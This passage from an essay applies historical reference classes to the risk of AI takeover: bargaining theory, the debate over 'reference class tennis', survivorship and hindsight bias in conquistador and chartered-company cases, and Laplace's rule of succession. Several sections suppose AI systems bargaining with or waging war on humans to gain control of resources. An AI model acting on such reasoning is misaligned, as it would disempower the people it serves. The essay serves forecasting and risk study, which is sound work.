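States and corporations have goals and can do things that no individual could, so on one view humans have lived alongside something like superintelligence for centuries. That record is reassuring about extinction but less so about control, because states tax and police nearly everyone alive. Freitas-Groff uses the share of resources that organisations hold as a rough guide to how much AI might come to control, but admits that it is hard to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to its members. A deeper difficulty is that a government needs people to collect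 its taxes and fight for it, and those people can refuse. Carvalho notes in passing that nations and companies always have humans in the loop, while autonomous AI might not. If people's ability to refuse is what has kept states tolerable, the record of states is too optimistic a guide to AI.

### Trade between unequal parties

Ege Erdil's example of the United States and Guatemala belongs to a class of cases in which the stronger side usually leaves the weaker one alone. Economists and political scientists argue that this should be common because war destroys things, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of this argument in 1995.

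Imagine that humans and a group of AIs are in dispute over resources worth 100. Both sides believe that the AIs would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 5. From fighting, the AIs can expect 90 − 5 = 85 and the humans 10 − 5 = 5. Any division that gives the AIs between 85 and 95 is therefore better for both sides than war. In general, if the AIs win with probability *p* and the costs are *c*₁ for them and *c*₂ for the humans, every division that gives the AIs between

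100*p* − *c*₁ and 100*p* + *c*₂

beats fighting (as long as it lies between 0 and 100). Some such division exists whenever war costs anything at all. The two sides don't have to share any values, and neither has to be nice. This is why some critics of AI risk think that the argument covers misaligned AI, and that people who expect war need to explain what would go wrong with the bargaining.

One reason AIs and humans might fail to reach a peaceful settlement is that they disagree about who would win a war. If the AIs put their chances at 99 percent and humans put their own at 50 percent, the AIs will insist on at least 94 percent of what is at stake and the humans on at least 45 percent. Those demands add up to 139 percent, so no division could satisfy both. Humans have often fought each other but have never fought AIs, so a large disagreement is easy to imagine.

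The balance of power may also shift. Suppose the AIs would win with probability 0.6 today but 0.95 next year. Humans can expect 35 from fighting now. Next year the AIs could insist on at least 90, leaving humans with at most 10. Ignoring whatever they would enjoy in the meantime, humans do better to fight now unless the AIs can make a promise that humans believe and that will still bind the AIs when they are stronger. AI capabilities are improving quickly, so this commitment problem looks more relevant to AI than to the United States and Guatemala.

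Even a successful bargain may leave humans with little. In the first example, humans avoid war and keep between 5 and 15 percent of the resources. If the AIs become almost certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, the most humans can hope to keep shrinks towards zero. The Nizam of Hyderabad, a powerful Indian ruler, kept his throne by signing treaties with the Company in 1798 and 1800 instead of fighting it, but he accepted its troops on his territory and gave up control of his foreign relations. This class should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of violent takeover by a fair amount, but the estimate of disempowerment by much less. Trade did not protect Bengal, which had done business with the Company for more than a century before Plassey.

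### Reference-class tennis

People who disagree about AI can keep answering one reference class with another indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about superhuman AI, calls this "reference class tennis". He was already using the phrase in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he criticizes several people for arguing this way. One had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson had put AI in a series with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and had extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky offered a third class, containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and concluded from it that people who expect things to go on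 much as before will look foolish. He argued that no one can tell which of the three is right until it is too late to matter.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people invoke the "outside view" to end a discussion. The evidence for the outside view comes from cases like homework. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, which is also when they said they usually finished. In such a case it makes sense to rely on the past and ignore the student's reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky compared it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already supplied many similar balls. He saw no reason to think that the same advice holds for predicting self-improving AI from farming, because the two are much less alike than one student's essays.

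Hanson called the charge unfair because he had spent more time than almost anyone arguing with Yudkowsky about the details. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the conversation, but maintained that this post had. More usefully, Hanson thought that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that what matters is how well tested one's categories are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are categories too, and someone who reasons from them should be able to show that they have worked before.

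The argument returned in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI might resemble Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that one could just as easily compare AI with software that acts without asking, such as high-frequency trading programs. Later in the discussion, he listed three signs of reference-class tennis: many classes are available and each person has a favourite, the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, and the speaker uses the class to shut down objections. He gave Socrates as an early example. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argued that souls survive death because opposites always come from each other, as waking comes from sleeping.

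One reader objected that this definition is inherently insulting, because nobody could admit to playing. Another accused Yudkowsky of playing too, by putting AI in the class of things best understood by studying the details and ignoring what happened in similar cases. That accusation has some merit, since detailed reasoning about new technology has its own track record, which is mixed.

Of the three marks, the comparison of differences is the most useful here because anyone can apply it. Mexico, Peru and Bengal resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI system. By Yudkowsky's standard, a rate based on them is therefore an analogy expressed as a percentage. That description is fair, and a forecaster who accepts it should treat the figure as tentative, but not necessarily as worthless.

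### Three replies

Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, even if none is perfect, and the spread of their rates gives some idea of the reasonable range. The exercise also shows which classes someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number. In his own collection, giving more weight to what humans did to other animals leads to more worry about AI. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a discussion, not settle it.

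The spread of rates across reference classes is informative only if the list of classes is not weighted toward one kind of precedent. If someone lists eight colonial classes and one class of inventions, the rates will cluster around the colonial figure whatever the truth about AI.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute for several years, recommended using several models and reference classes together. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose it. Computer chips show why a second model helps. Chip speeds rose for decades, and a forecaster who extended the trend would have been right until about 2004, when it broke. Engineers had warned that very small transistors leak current, and by 2001 the industry's planning document said that progress could stall as early as 2003. Yet the same document still projected speeds that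 proved much too high. A forecaster who relied on the trend or the industry's targets without considering the physics would have missed the break.

*Multitudinous outside views* also recommends consulting several models, because different experts bring different reference classes, such as North Korean men for a demographer and dictators for a political scientist. But this leaves open how much each should count. In the comments, the essay's writer doubted that weights were the real answer and had more hope for understanding causes. One unsatisfied reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of the following year.

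Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the case for Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque as precedents, also proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed people using it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas because they sounded weird, and he guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that made the outside view respectable tested a much narrower practice, so he thought they did not justify the same trust in the other methods. He still liked reference classes, but wanted people to say when they were using one.

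Yudkowsky predicted that Kokotajlo's advice wouldn't work, because people would start calling their favourite analogy "reference class forecasting" and carry on as before. Another reader thought that even treating this year's Christmas shopping like last year's takes some judgement, so the difference between a true reference class and an analogy is a matter of degree. A third rarely saw the confusion that Kokotajlo described and would have dropped only the word "the" from "the outside view". He worried that people who gave up weak outside views would replace them with even weaker chains of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about which mistake is more common, and nobody had counted. A forecaster working from historical takeovers loses nothing by following Kokotajlo's advice, because "four of the eleven wars" is much more informative than "the outside view".

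### Tests that limit the game

No rule will pick out the one right class, but a few habits make it harder to choose a class for its answer.

One approach is to define the reference class before knowing how often its members took over. This is hard with famous conquests because everyone knows how the conquest of Mexico ended. It helps to describe the class without names, as in "armed trading organisations with a base in a larger society", and to have someone else find the members. A forecaster who changes the description after seeing the count should publish both versions.

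Another way to choose between reference classes is to state the causal feature that makes each one relevant. People who cite earlier inventions may have in mind that societies notice a danger and fix it in time, which is such a feature. The fact that people feared those inventions is not, because fear of a technology has no obvious effect on whether it can take control. For Dwarkesh Patel's comparison, the feature would be rivalry among local rulers, which led them to pay for the newcomer's help. A critic can then ask whether rival governments would treat AI systems the same way, which is a better question than whether a language model resembles Cortés.

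A forecaster who chooses precedents by a stated feature also has to accept the other cases that share it. Anyone who relies on societies fixing dangers in time must include leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades after doctors first warned about it. Patel's feature covers the East India Company in Bengal and the Manchus in China, but it also covers Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy who built a powerful modern army for a Maratha ruler in the 1780s and 1790s. De Boigne had the weapons, the skill and an employer with many enemies, but he never took power and went home rich.

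## Collecting cases without picking the winners

Anyone who lists takeovers from memory will unintentionally leave out most of the failures, an error called survivorship bias. People looking for precedents for AI takeover think of Robert Clive and the East India Company, which is famous because it conquered. They rarely think of Benoît de Boigne, because he took over nothing, even though he commanded a much larger army than Clive had at Plassey. The Swedes, the Danes and even the Genoese founded companies on the same model as the East India Company, according to Asian Review of Books' *Outsourcing Empire*, but most people could not name anything they did.

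### What forgetting does to a rate

Suppose 100 small groups of outsiders had a chance to take over a larger society, and 10 succeeded. Later writers remember 90 percent of the successes, because the winners left palaces, archives and descendants. They remember only 10 percent of the failures, because many left no survivors to write about them. A list made from memory then has 9 successes and 9 failures, so the success rate appears to be 50 percent instead of 10.

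The general rule is easiest to state in odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. A rate of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If a success gets onto the list with probability *s* and a failure with probability *f*, then

odds on the list = true odds × *s* / *f*.

In the example, *s*/*f* is 0.9/0.1, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Only this ratio affects the odds, so if writers forgot 90 percent of the successes and 90 percent of the failures, the list would be short but its rate would be about right.

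| True rate | Rate on the list if *s*/*f* = 3 | If *s*/*f* = 9 | If *s*/*f* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% | 93% |

A forecaster with a rough estimate of the ratio can use the formula in reverse to correct the list's odds. This doesn't work for a list with no failures, such as Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. The odds of success on that list are infinite, and they stay infinite when divided by 9 or by 900, so the forecaster first needs to find at least a few failures.

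Researchers can estimate how many failed expeditions they missed by using capture-recapture, a method for counting fish in a lake. Two researchers search separately. If the first finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists, then the second found 30 percent of the first's cases. If she also found about 30 percent of all failures, the total is about 15/0.3 = 50. The true total is probably higher, because both researchers will tend to find the same well-documented disasters, and that overlap makes their searches look more thorough than they were.

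### The search for failed conquistadors

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He listed it among the possible explanations for the conquests and labelled it a wrong answer. He argued that someone who searches all of history for astonishing conquerors will find people like Alexander and Genghis Khan, who could just be very talented or very lucky. His own three came from one small region at one time, and dozens of less successful conquerors followed them. He also denied that the conquistadors had "many failed attempts and a few successes".

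Kokotajlo had further evidence. On the morning he started writing, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro but had never heard of Albuquerque. He predicted that there would be other stories like theirs from around the same time, and went looking for one. The search took about 20 minutes, he said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a short talk from June 2020.

The clustering is decent evidence that the Spanish and Portuguese had some advantage, but much weaker evidence of how often they won, which is what a base rate needs. Finding Albuquerque has the same limit, because someone searching for another successful conqueror can learn that one exists but won't come across the captain whose ships sank on the way. Spending twenty minutes on failed conquistadors would have been a better test of the claim about failures.

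After the talk, an audience member asked whether any known conquistadors had tried and failed. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that the same thing very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. He didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world, but thought that attempts to conquer India had probably failed before one succeeded. In the comments under the transcript, somebody recalled reading that India had been conquered 19 times in 21 attempts, "or something like that", but nobody gave a source. Even if the figure is accurate, chroniclers surely recorded successful invasions more reliably than armies that turned back. If they were nine times as likely to record a success as a failure, the recorded success rate of 90 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 51 percent.

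Some of the failures are easy to name. Francisco Hernández de Córdoba lost about half his men fighting the Maya in Yucatán in 1517, two years before Cortés landed. *The Conquest of the Americas (Fifteenth and Sixteenth Centuries)* recounts how the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez after Cortés in 1520, and how Narváez lost although he had twice as many men. Narváez tried again in Florida in 1528, marching inland with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico alive. The same year, the Welsers, a German banking family, got the right to conquer and govern Venezuela, and they spent nearly two decades sending expeditions after gold that wasn't there. As a private firm with a royal licence to take over a country, the Welsers resemble the East India Company more closely than Cortés does, yet discussions of AI rarely mention them. Francisco Vázquez de Coronado went north from Mexico in 1540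 to look for golden cities and came home two years later with nothing.

Hernando de Soto is the most instructive of them. He had fought under Pizarro in Peru and returned to Spain rich. In 1539 he landed in Florida with some 600 men, more than three times Pizarro's original force, and took local chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done with the emperor. He spent three years marching through what is now the southeastern United States and died beside the Mississippi. About half his men survived. De Soto had horses, steel, experience and a large force, so a lack of these can't explain his failure.

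That makes six failures in about thirty years, counting Narváez twice, and these are only the famous ones. Kokotajlo's guess of six to twelve is probably too low, even for the Americas.

Accounts of the successes also tend to give the invaders' numbers at their smallest. In *Conquest of the Incas*, an essay that Kokotajlo recommends, Lakeman (2025) gives Cortés about 400 Spanish soldiers at the start, against an empire of about six million people, and Pizarro about 180. Both forces later grew to more than 1,000. Reinforcements came because the news was good, so the starting figure understates the size of the army that won. One of Lakeman's main sources for Mexico is the memoir of Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés and had also been with Hernández de Córdoba in 1517. If Díaz had died in Yucatán on the earlier expedition, there would be one fewer account of both.

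### Parties that met no empire

Kokotajlo counts prizes rather than expeditions, so he can reasonably reply to this list that a party which starved in a forest never had an empire to conquer. With two successes and his own guess of six to twelve failures, the success rate is between 14 and 25 percent if the starved parties count as trials, and 100 percent if they don't.

Whether to count parties that found nobody to rule depends on what the rate is for. An AI system would not have to search for human society, because people built it and it already runs on their computers. It therefore makes sense to leave these parties out of a forecast about AI, just as one would leave out a ship that sank in mid-Atlantic.

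But most of the failed expeditions on the list did find people to conquer. The Maya beat Hernández de Córdoba in battle. De Soto met chiefdoms with thousands of people, stored food and armies, and he could make their chiefs obey him for a few weeks but could not establish lasting rule. The Aztec and Inca emperors had already built systems for collecting tribute and labour from millions of people, and whoever controlled the emperor or his capital could take those systems over. The chiefdoms de Soto met had no such system. The Maya were also divided, among many small states, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. So "two out of two" may be roughly right for small European forces attacking large American empires, but the rate for societies in general was much lower.

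Narváez's defeat in 1520 is harder to classify. He was competing with Cortés for control of Mexico, and other Spaniards beat him. When several outsiders compete for one society, most of them fail even if the society falls. Counting outsiders gives one success in two here, while counting host societies gives one in one. The second count better fits the question of whether humans will keep control, because they could lose it even if most of the competing AI systems fail.

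Invaders also choose their targets, and they mostly leave the strong ones alone. HistoryNet describes the Japanese battles of Nagashino (1575) and Sekigahara (1600) as equal to anything in the Western warfare of the time. Even the best European commander, with his whole army, would have had a chance in either battle only on a very good day, so Europeans behaved cautiously in Japan. Hardly any of them tried to conquer it, so Japan adds no failed European conquest to the record.

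Suppose, with invented numbers, that an invader would have a 60 percent chance of conquering each of three weak societies and a 5 percent chance of conquering each of seven strong ones. If invaders attack only the weak ones, the recorded success rate will be about 60 percent, although the average over all ten is (3 × 60 + 7 × 5)/10, or 21.5 percent. More archival research can't correct this, because the missing invasions never took place. The correction may be unnecessary, though, because a patient AI could also wait for a good moment, and the rate among chosen targets would then be more relevant.

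### Sharman and the false story

The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks many histories of European expansion suffer from this kind of selection. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), as quoted in the *Asian Review of Books*, he says that joining up Western victories from Cortés to Plassey and into the nineteenth century produces "a false story of four centuries of Western dominance".

His own summary of the years from 1500 to 1750 is very different. Except where disease gave them a large advantage, Europeans could not beat even middling powers, and their trading posts in Asia and Africa mostly survived because local rulers tolerated them. Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak* copies out a passage about Kandy, a kingdom in the mountains of Ceylon that the Portuguese invaded in 1594, 1630 and 1638. Each time the Kandyans, who fought mainly with bows and spears, avoided open battle,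 attacked the supply lines and destroyed the army, and the Portuguese commander died. Spain and Portugal also failed in North Africa, where they committed far more resources than they ever sent across the Atlantic or to the East. Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak* reports that when European states fielded large armies against the Ottomans, they lost more often than they won. The Portuguese lost Mombasa, in East Africa, to the Omanis in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications.

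These cases are evidence against the idea that European invaders nearly always won. They also make Albuquerque look less typical, since he wisely took ports and left the interior alone. But they add fewer failures to the count than there were wars. Under the earlier definitions, three wars by one organisation against one kingdom are a single trial, so Kandy adds one failure. The wars against the Ottomans add none because they were fought between large states, not by small groups of outsiders trying to gain control.

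Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* explains European expansion before the Industrial Revolution partly by the Europeans' ability to win local support and allies, which is also a large part of Kokotajlo's account. But Sharman gives even more weight to their deference to powerful rulers. A company that defers to an emperor to keep its warehouse is certainly not a successful conqueror, but it isn't really a failed one either.

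There are good reasons not to adopt Sharman's picture wholesale. His period ends in 1750, seven years before Plassey, so it leaves out the takeover that people who worry about AI cite most. StrategyPage complains that he never properly explains how the British came to rule India. Sharman also correctly points out that the European empires eventually fell. That matters a great deal for whether disempowerment would be permanent, but less if a takeover only has to last 20 years. The empires' eventual fall also didn't help people who had lived under them much earlier, such as Bengali taxpayers in 1770.

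A book written to correct a one-sided story may also be one-sided in the opposite direction. This may be true of the Oxford scholar Simon Park's work, which recasts early European exploration as a series of disasters, according to The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists*. Such books are excellent sources of failures, but their examples are no more a fair sample than Kokotajlo's. If a writer is three times as likely to mention a failure as a success, a true success rate of 10 percent will look like less than 4 percent.

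### A list of chartered companies

To avoid selecting only successful takeovers, researchers can use a sampling frame, a list of all eligible cases made without regard to how they ended. Chartered companies suit this method better than conquistadors do because each company needed a charter before it could begin, and the charter remained in the archives whether or not the venture succeeded.

The obvious starting point is *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), in which Phillips and Sharman compare successful and failed "company-states", their term for firms with shareholders and directors that also kept armies, taxed people and ran courts. The book and studies of the French firms together provide eleven companies chartered before 1800: the English, Dutch, Danish, Swedish, Genoese and French East India Companies, the Dutch and French West India Companies, the Royal African Company, the Hudson's Bay Company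 and the Russian-American Company.

Historians still find those companies the most interesting. A wider search adds at least nine others, none of which came to rule a large population: the Virginia Company, the Massachusetts Bay Company, the Company of New France, a short-lived Portuguese East India Company, the Danish West India Company, the Swedish and Brandenburg African companies, the Company of Scotland and the Ostend Company.

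Under a strict definition, a company ruled a large population if its own officials collected taxes from at least a million people for at least 20 years before 1800. Only the English East India Company in Bengal meets this definition. A looser definition also includes companies that dominated that many people through local rulers, which adds the Dutch East India Company on Java. By the later eighteenth century, the kings there depended on the Dutch to keep their thrones.

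| Frame | Companies | Ruled a large population, strict | Ruled a large population, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better-known companies | 11 | 1 (9%) | 2 (18%) |
| With the lesser-known ones | 20 | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |

Adding nine obscure companies roughly halves the rate, which shows that the original list had survivorship bias even though it looked reasonable. A thorough search would find more such companies and lower the rate further. The number of takeovers is unlikely to change, since a company that had ruled millions of people would be hard to overlook.

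The frame has other weaknesses. The English company kept armed men in several Indian states, each a separate trial under the earlier definitions, so counting by host society would give more trials and more takeovers. The closing date excludes the companies of the late nineteenth century, such as the British South Africa Company, which had machine guns and worked for governments that already dominated the world. And many of the twenty never tried to rule anyone. Asian Review of Books notes that the English company avoided taking large territories until about the mid-eighteenth century because governing them was expensive. The Mughals could have expelled it at any time before then.

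Even so, one or two out of 20 is a much better starting point than one out of one, though estimating a probability from so few successes takes further care.

### Knowing how it ended

A complete list won't protect an estimator from hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the best-known experiments on the bias. One of them uses the Company's war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814.

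Fischhoff had people read a short passage about the war. It mentioned, for example, that the British troops suffered from extreme heat and cold and that their officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war ended, but each group got a different ending, so most of them read something false. Everyone then estimated, from the information in the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been.

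| Ending | Average probability from readers given no ending | Average probability from readers given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every ending seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to people who thought it had happened, whether or not it had. The ending also changed which details in the passage seemed relevant to them. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, they overestimated what other people had known.

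FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. Seda and colleagues concluded from their own failed attempt in 2025 that the original has low replicability. A related experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found an effect of about ten points. Participants gave the real outcome an average probability of 59 percent when asked to judge with hindsight, and the same people gave it 49 percent when later told to judge as if they didn't know it. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's second experiment because it suggests that people can set aside what they know if asked in the right way. The bias is probably real, but it may be smaller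 and easier to correct than the 1975 figures suggest.

Hindsight can also bias a base rate, even though a base rate only counts what happened. The estimator has to decide which failures were trials, and that means judging whether they ever had a chance. De Soto's march looks hopeless to anyone who knows that there was no second Peru in North America, but neither he nor the men who sold their property to go with him knew that. Cortés's plan would look just as hopeless if he had died on the night he fought his way out of Tenochtitlán. Suppose a frame has 5 takeovers and 45 failures, and the estimator throws out 20 of the failures because they "could never have worked". Each exclusion will seem like common sense, but together they raise the rate from 10 percent to about 17 percent.

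Hindsight also distorts how people explain a case. Once they know that the Spanish won, they see the alliance with Tlaxcala as decisive and the near-starvation as a minor setback. If the Spanish had lost, people could cite the same facts as evidence that the commander was reckless and relied on people he had no reason to trust.

### Guarding against both errors

An estimator should fix the definitions and the rule for which cases to include before looking up any outcomes. For companies, that means writing down the dates, the kind of charter and the minimum number of armed men, and then taking every company that fits. The estimator shouldn't later drop the Genoese company for being too small to matter, because any size requirement should have been in the rule from the start.

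To reduce hindsight bias, scorers should not know how the cases ended. One researcher summarises each venture up to a fixed point, say a year after the landing, and leaves out the names. Two others then separately score it for features such as local allies, better weapons and whether control was within reach, and nobody looks at the endings until the scores are in. This works well for the Danes in southern India but badly for Cortés, whom every scorer will recognise. Letters and reports from before the outcome help somewhat, since their writers didn't know the ending either. Psychologists who study the bias also recommend asking, "Had someone told me the opposite, would I have believed it?", though when they first proposed this they admitted they had no evidence that it worked.

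Estimators can also write down what they expect to find before they read. Kokotajlo had based his post on Wikipedia articles. In 2020, before starting a 1,400-page history of the two conquests, he published a list of predictions, most with probabilities, to make it harder to bend new facts to fit his old opinion. He scored the predictions afterwards.

Several of his predictions were right. He had been 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the epidemic, and he did, partly because Cortés had controlled the capital for months before smallpox arrived. He had been 90 percent confident that Pizarro planned his campaign around Cortés's experience, and he found that Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés. Other predictions were less accurate. He had been 60 percent confident that he would find evidence that disease helped the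 Spanish keep control afterwards. He decided that he probably hadn't, but admitted that he might have forgotten the prediction by the time he reached the relevant chapters. He had ranked steel armour as the most important technology, with only 20 percent confidence in his full ranking, and ended up putting horses first. He hadn't considered ships, although a small fleet that the Spanish built on the lake around Tenochtitlán may have been necessary for the final victory.

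Few people make predictions before reading a history book, and the misses make Kokotajlo's exercise more credible. But one reader pointed out that it was often unclear what would count as a correct prediction. Many of the predictions were also about what Kokotajlo himself would conclude, and he was the only judge. The main problem for estimating a base rate is that every prediction was about Mexico or Peru. Good predictions about these two successes can show that someone understands why they happened, but give no information about how many other expeditions failed. He could have addressed this by, for example, predicting what share of armed Spanish expeditions to the mainland before 1600 ended in lasting control, and then counting.

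### Whether the conquerors were just lucky

In a comment on his own post, Kokotajlo worried that the conquistadors might all have just been lucky, and that the explanation was an observer selection effect, in which the evidence people can see depends on their being there to see it. He compared this idea to a conspiracy theory and didn't think it plausible, but he was struck by how lucky the conquistadors seem in the stories.

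The clearest examples of such effects involve extinction. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, quotes an argument that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published in 2005. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, which seems to show that planet-wide catastrophes are rare. But if intelligent observers take more than four billion years to evolve, all observers will find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They could be the lucky exceptions in a universe where catastrophes sterilise a typical neighbourhood every thousand years. (Thomas disputes a related argument, that this kind of selection makes past catastrophes look rarer than they were and that people should therefore raise their estimates of the danger.)

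The conquistadors fit this pattern only if their victory made a big difference to whether anyone is around to ask about them. In the formula for survivorship bias, let *s* be the chance that somebody later asks whether small groups can take over empires, given that Cortés and Pizarro won, and let *f* be the same chance given that they lost. With extinction, *f* is zero because nobody is left to ask, and the distortion has no limit. But if the Aztecs had defeated Cortés, there would still have been plenty of people in Mexico, Spain and elsewhere, and some of them would presumably have written about conquest. To make a 10 percent chance of victory look like 50 percent, the question would have to be nine times as likely to come up if the Spanish won as if they lost. One could argue that American silver led to European science, then to computers, and finally to people who worry about AI, but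 that effect seems unlikely to be large enough to produce a factor of nine.

Ordinary survivorship bias is enough to explain the apparent luck. If a dozen or more reckless expeditions set out and a couple of them bring down empires, the successful ones will have had many narrow escapes, because equally reckless expeditions that didn't escape failed. Narváez's men in Florida killed their horses for food, built boats and drifted along the Gulf coast until storms scattered them. With better weather, they might have been among the lucky ones.

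## Computing a probability from very few cases

Dividing the number of takeovers by the number of trials gives a rate of 100 percent for Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque, and a rate of zero for AI, which has never taken over a society. Neither figure is credible, because a few trials can't show that a takeover is certain or impossible. With thousands of trials, the rate would be close to the true probability. With three, or even twenty, the forecaster needs a formula that allows for uncertainty.

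### The rule of succession

The oldest such formula is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century. After *k* events in *n* trials, the chance of the event in the next trial is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance *p*, and that someone who knows nothing about *p* should treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior.

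The rule follows from these assumptions without calculus. Suppose a red ball lands at random on a line one metre long, and *p* is its distance in metres from the left end. Then *n* white balls land at random, and each one that lands to the left of the red ball counts as a takeover. Each has a chance *p* of doing so, and *k* of them do. The *n* + 1 balls divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps, of which *k* + 1 are to the left of the red ball. Someone who knows only the order of the balls should think the next white ball equally likely to land in any gap, so the chance that it counts as a takeover is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three takeovers in three trials, four of the five gaps are to the left of the red ball, so the chance is 80 percent.

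The same derivation in calculus starts from the chance of getting *k* takeovers and *n* − *k* failures in a particular order, which is *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). With a uniform prior, the posterior (the distribution of *p* after seeing the cases) is proportional to this expression. The average of *p* over the posterior is then

∫ *p*^(*k*+1) (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) d*p* / ∫ *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) d*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2),

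where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Laplace's own example made the rule notorious and has been ridiculed ever since. Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace took history to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. But Laplace added at once that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes the days and seasons. A forecaster who applies his rule to conquests likewise leaves out everything known about Cortés except that he won.

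### Other priors

A uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because before any evidence it makes zero takeovers in ten trials exactly as likely as five or ten. Someone who thinks that small groups usually fail to conquer large societies would need a different prior.

The usual way to express a different opinion is a Beta prior, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The forecaster chooses *a* and *b*, and setting both to 1 gives back the uniform prior. Multiplying this density by *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) simply adds *k* to *a* and *n* − *k* to *b*, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, and its average is

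(*k* + *a*) / (*n* + *a* + *b*).

In effect, the forecaster adds *a* imaginary takeovers and *b* imaginary failures to the record. Under Laplace's rule, the forecaster adds one of each. Someone who initially thinks one attempt in ten succeeds might add one takeover and nine failures. Someone more confident in that estimate could add ten takeovers and ninety failures.

The Jeffreys prior adds only half a takeover and half a failure, which gives an estimate of (*k* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1). It puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, so it suits someone who suspects that attempts of a given kind either nearly always work or nearly always fail. Because it adds less to the record, it takes fewer real cases to outweigh it.

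### The conquistadors and the companies

The table shows estimates from both priors for the three conquerors alone, with the six failed expeditions named earlier, and with twelve failures, the upper end of Kokotajlo's guess. It also shows estimates for the chartered companies under the strict and loose definitions of ruling a large population. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Record | Plain share | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
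|---|---|---|---|
| Conquerors alone, 3 in 3 | 100% | 80% (40–99%) | 88% (46–100%) |
| With 6 failures, 3 in 9 | 33% | 36% (12–65%) | 35% (10–65%) |
| With 12 failures, 3 in 15 | 20% | 24% (7–46%) | 22% (6–44%) |
| Better-known companies, strict, 1 in 11 | 9% | 15% (2–38%) | 13% (1–35%) |
| Better-known companies, loose, 2 in 11 | 18% | 23% (5–48%) | 21% (4–47%) |
| All companies found, strict, 1 in 20 | 5% | 9% (1–24%) | 7% (0.5–21%) |
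| All companies found, loose, 2 in 20 | 10% | 14% (3–30%) | 12% (2–28%) |

Adding six failures to the conquerors' record lowers the estimate by 44 percentage points, while switching priors never changes it by more than eight. Looking for failed expeditions is therefore more useful than debating whether to use the Jeffreys prior. The estimate also depends on what counts as a takeover. If taking ports doesn't count, Albuquerque is excluded, and two takeovers in eight trials give 30 percent with a uniform prior (7–60 percent).

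For the companies, one takeover in 20 is 5 percent, but Laplace's formula gives 9 percent because it adds an imaginary takeover to a record that contains only one real one. This is a weakness of the rule, since an assumption meant to express ignorance nearly doubles the estimate.

### What the intervals cover

Each interval contains the middle 95 percent of the posterior. If the prior is reasonable and the trials were alike and independent, the true rate has a 95 percent probability of lying inside the interval.

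Only the average matters for a bet on a single new trial, but the width of the interval shows how far new evidence could move the estimate. After three wins in three trials, one failure would lower the estimate from 80 to 67 percent, whereas after 300 wins in 300 it would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

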